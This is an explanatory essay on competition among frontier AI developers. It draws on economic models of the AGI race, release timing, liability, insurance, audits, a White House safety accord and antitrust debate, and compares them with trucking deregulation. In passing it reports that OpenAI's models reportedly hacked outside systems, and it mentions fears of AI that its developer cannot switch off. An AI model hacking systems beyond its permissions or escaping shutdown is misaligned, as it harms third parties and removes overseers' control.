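*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or beat people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

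A much simpler contest shows why. Suppose the industry spends $100 million on speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that spending. Spending another $1 million raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5 percentage points if there are two equal firms, and by about 0.9 points if there are ten. But if only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, a firm's spending on safety matters half the time with two firms and only a tenth of the time with ten.

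The key condition in the full model is a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from AGI when the market is below that size, but above it they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In an invented example, three equal firms race for a $90 billion prize. There is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe, which would wipe out the prize and cost each firm $100 billion. A firm that races expects to win $15 billion and lose $50 billion, for a net loss of $35 billion. If it drops out and the other two continue just as dangerously, it expects to lose $50 billion. All three would be better off if nobody raced, but none gains by stopping alone.

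*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result. In its model, the danger appears in every firm's payoffs and cancels out of the decision about when to act, so even the risk of an enormous catastrophe deters no firm. The danger cancels out completely only if one firm's restraint leaves it unchanged. In the example, a firm would do better to drop out if doing so cut the chance of a catastrophe from 50 percent to below 35 percent.

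A trucking firm's position is different because most of its crash costs come from its own crashes, not its rivals'. It therefore still has a financial reason to operate safely, though not always a strong enough one.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, extra money can make the race safer because firms spend part of it on safety. Because the effect depends on market size, AI developers may not respond to more money as railroads did in the 1980s, when they repaired their track.

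### Releasing a model too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release their products. In its model, two identical firms can each release an AI system now or test it first and decide later. A safe system earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes a disaster and the firm pays part of the damage. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows. The model also allows the two systems to share flaws, because developers use similar methods.

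Suppose a safe system earns $100 million per period for the whole market, and an unsafe one costs $450 million in liability. There is an 80 percent chance that both firms' systems are safe and a 20 percent chance that neither is. A period of testing would reveal which. A firm that releases first keeps 75 percent of the market. If both release now, they split the market and the liability equally. The table gives one firm's expected profit over two periods.

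| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | $35 million | $50 million |
| Firm tests first | $20 million | $40 million |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested systems and earn $35 million each, although each would have earned $40 million if both had tested first.

With perfect tests, the payoffs imply that a firm will release early even when its rival waits if

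δ × P × (k − ½) > λL − (1 − λ)

All amounts are relative to the profit from a safe system. The left-hand side is what the firm gains later by being first, where P is the chance that both systems are safe, k is the first firm's market share, and δ is the weight the firm gives to later profits. The right-hand side is the expected loss from releasing an untested system in the first period, where λ is the chance that it is unsafe and L is the liability. In the example, the gain is 0.2 and the loss is 0.1.

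Firms can also race because each fears the other will release first. If the first firm to release keeps only 60 percent of the market, each firm prefers to test as long as the other does. But if one firm releases now, the other earns $35 million by doing the same and $32 million by waiting. So the outcome is stable if both firms wait or if both release now, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

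Competition can also make firms wait too long to release. If tests are poor and the systems share the same flaws, a firm can learn more by watching its rival's release. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, even when they would earn more together by releasing early. Choi and colleagues find that as systems become more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the danger is high enough, neither firm releases early, with or without competition.

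In the example, liability above $600 million would make both firms test first. The total damage to society does not affect their decision, only the part they have to pay. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm's private incentives match society's when

L = D / (1 + C)

where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers relative to the firm's profit. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm and a disaster would do $30 billion of damage, the right liability is $10 billion. Correct liability does not remove the advantage of being first, though, so two competing firms may still rush.

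The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent any further harm, as a trucking firm can by parking a truck with bad brakes. The people most worried about AI fear a system that its developer could not switch off, or a disaster too large to recover from. If they are right, early release would be more dangerous than in the model, and learning from it would be much less useful.

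### Money, time and new firms

The table compares the industries on the points that mattered most in freight.

| | Trucking after 1980 | Railroads after 1980 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | Profits fell, and some firms lost money | Profits rose from a low level | High costs, but plentiful investment |
| New firms | Thousands, mostly very small | Small lines, no large ones | Few can afford to compete at the frontier |
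| Who suffers the harm | People on the road, with some insurance | Largely the railroad, its customers and workers | Possibly people everywhere |
| Outside checks | Federal safety rules and inspectors | Federal safety rules and inspectors | Mostly voluntary testing and audits |
| Serious accidents | Thousands a year | Thousands of train accidents in 1980 | Smaller incidents, no catastrophe |

The finding that money-losing trucking firms tend to crash more has little direct bearing on the leading AI developers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic planned a public share sale that could value it above $2 trillion, and Karpf notes that it had been profitable for two straight quarters. A weaker developer, or an industry whose investors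 had lost patience, might be more like trucking.

For now, the better parallel for AI developers is the most profitable trucking firms in GAO's study, which may have had more accidents than firms with middling profits because they were short of time. A boom makes delay more expensive. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, an extra month of testing postpones $1 billion in revenue, even if the testing itself costs little.

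New firms probably matter differently in AI, too. Thousands of inexperienced truckers could enter after 1980, but they drove so few miles that they had little effect on the national crash rate. AI has fewer entrants because the cost of building the most capable models has grown so quickly. Choi and colleagues write that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast. But one careless developer might do damage far out of proportion to its market share. The earlier formula, which weights new trucking firms by their share of miles, would then understate the danger.

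This does not mean the government should protect existing AI developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having fewer firms helps in some circumstances, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The ICC did something similar in trucking for 45 years, mainly protecting established truckers from competition. Licensing AI developers could also protect established firms unless the regulator judged applicants on safety alone.

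Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its lead. The size of the firms a rule covers can affect whether it favors the leading developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it adds less to the costs of smaller rivals.

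### Who pays for the harm

A truck crash happens at one place and usually has an identifiable victim who can sue, so the carrier and its insurer pay for at least part of the harm. Railroads pay for a larger share of the harm they cause.

Some harm from AI is equally local. A developer whose chatbot gives one customer dangerous medical advice could face an ordinary lawsuit. But the catastrophes people fear could cause damage worth more than everything the developer owns. Limited liability would then weaken its incentive to prevent harm, as it does for a trucking firm with little capital, but on a much larger scale. In the worst cases, there might be no functioning court to hear a lawsuit.

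Insurance would also work less well if many AI systems failed together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, give or take about three. If all the customers use the same model and a single flaw would hit them all, it can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and a $1 billion bill in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital and has much less experience to base its prices on.

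An insurer could still require audits or refuse to cover a reckless developer. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes frontier developers as racing aggressively for market share, and a developer in a hurry may prefer to go without coverage, which the law does not allow trucking companies to do.

### Safety checks on AI developers

When Congress deregulated trucking prices in 1980, federal safety rules had existed for decades, so trucking firms that cut prices still had to follow those rules. AI developers are already competing while governments work out what the safety rules should be.

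The US government, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests some AI models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). In August the White House reviewed a broader framework with the companies, but Fortune (2026) reported that participation was voluntary and that the government had no plans to publish the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes complaints from smaller developers. Their complaint is reasonable, because firms can't prepare for a test without access to its details.

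On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding". Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord contains no penalties and does not limit how fast developers move.

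Outside evaluators may soon see more than truck auditors do. Amodei proposed giving them "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice problems that would not show up in a short test before release. But unlike roadside inspectors, who do not need a trucker's consent, they depend on the company's continued permission.

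Mandatory checks were still under discussion in Washington in 2026. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. A congressional discussion draft from the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

Audits would be harder to design for AI than for trucks. Researchers could use thousands of trucking firms' accident records to check which audit questions predicted crashes. Brakes also change slowly, so a good inspection rule can last for decades. A fixed checklist for AI could soon be out of date. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argues for new policy mainly because of the pace of AI, reports that within four years models went from barely writing coherent code to writing most of the code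 at major AI companies.

### Accidents too rare to count

More than 5,000 people a year die in US truck crashes, and researchers still disagree about whether deregulation slightly raised or lowered that number. No such figures exist for AI catastrophes. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 20 percent every year, there would be a 51 percent chance of going three years without one. A few years without a catastrophe therefore provide little reassurance, and by the time the record became informative, it would be too late.

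Regulators face a similar problem with small trucking firms, so they look at violations as well as crashes. AI developers also have smaller incidents, some of them serious. Basu describes the accord as a response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far and cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems.

Incidents like these are worth counting, preferably per hour of use, as researchers count truck crashes per mile. But it is uncertain which small failures predict a catastrophe. Even in trucking, some kinds of violation did not predict crashes.

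### What developers have done under pressure

Direct evidence shows that developers take their rivals into account when they write safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

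Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception. In February 2026 the company dropped its main commitment, which was to pause training or delay the release of new models if its safety measures lagged behind their capabilities. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

These clauses may be written in good faith. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous system, one more may add little risk, and a developer that stops may lose its influence over how the technology is used. But every developer can make this argument, including the first one to misjudge what its rivals are doing. In trucking, by contrast, a carrier that drives with worn brakes can't defend itself by pointing out that its competitors do the same.

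Decisions about releases are harder to interpret. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Faster tests may be just as good, so the time spent on them is a weak measure of care. The report Basu cites is more troubling, because it says OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began.

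Developers have also delayed plans, citing safety. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone could download, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests, and the company released it the next month. In September 2026 he said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The second delay may have been more important, because shareholders can add to the pressure for growth, as they did at some railroads.

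These cases show that competition affects some decisions, but nobody has a list of all the releases that developers considered delaying. Reporters are more likely to hear about a dispute than about a month of uneventful testing, so the controversial releases may not be typical, just as the worst crashes are not typical of trucking.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

If competition keeps one developer from slowing down alone, all of them could slow down together. Gan estimates the effect with a model in which three developers go from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent.

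Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from data. He then set the strength of the contest at the level that would make developers choose to race that fast. His result that the contest explains most of the speed therefore depends heavily on his assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap between racing and coordination by his averaged measure, compared with 65 percent in the main version.

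Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds that a single developer's restraint can lead rivals to slow down. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that companies may sincerely support industry-wide rules because a common rule reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

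A private agreement is risky under US antitrust law because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the leading developers to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI. He wrote that the government might need to grant a narrow waiver for some of these conversations. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day.

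Four subscribers to AI services sued the companies six days later. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, but object to an agreement that would give paying customers slower improvements.

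The Trump administration was unsympathetic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

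Antitrust specialists mostly opposed an exemption too, but many wanted the agencies to explain what is allowed. A common suggestion in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that the agencies answer companies' questions quickly through letters and advisory opinions. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Sharing the results of a dangerous-capability test is much easier to defend than agreeing not to release a better model before a set date.

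One of the Chamber's experts mentioned a 1978 Supreme Court decision that is closely relevant to the trucking debate. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The Court rejected this defense, ruling that an industry could not justify a private restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

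The critics of trucking deregulation made much the same argument as the engineers, but the truckers' own antitrust exemption had mainly protected their profits. An exemption for AI developers could do the same if they were free to decide how slowly to improve their products. A government safety rule would avoid this problem, because each company would obey the law instead of making an agreement with its rivals. Federal limits on driving hours, for example, slow down every carrier without requiring any agreement among them.

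### Evidence that competition can reward safety

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) is one of the few studies to look for a race to the bottom in a real industry. It examined how aviation was adopting AI and found little sign of such a race. Companies were introducing AI slowly where a failure could cause a crash, because of strict regulation, the difficulty of proving such systems safe and the industry's own caution.

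Aviation shows that an industry can have both intense competition and a very good safety record. But the industry Hunt studied had learned from decades of accidents, and its regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. His result, like the trucking case, supports the conclusion that competition does less harm when strong safety rules are already in place. It applies less to AI developers that can release a product without anyone's approval.

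Even in aviation, the protection sometimes fails. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and hurry the aircraft's development.

In AI, too, customers may put some pressure on developers to be safe. Businesses have good reason to avoid a model that leaks their data or deletes their files. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued at the signing of the White House accord that trust and innovation do not conflict because "safety is how trust is earned". CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, is more cautious and finds that users may demand more or less safety depending on how AI companies choose to make money.

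Customers will mostly reward safety that they can observe and that benefits them. A company can tell whether a model makes mistakes in its accounts, but it can't easily tell whether the developer has tested the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. And it may not pay more for a model that refuses to help. Similarly, freight customers can't easily tell whether a trucker's brakes are worn, and they may not pay more for good ones.
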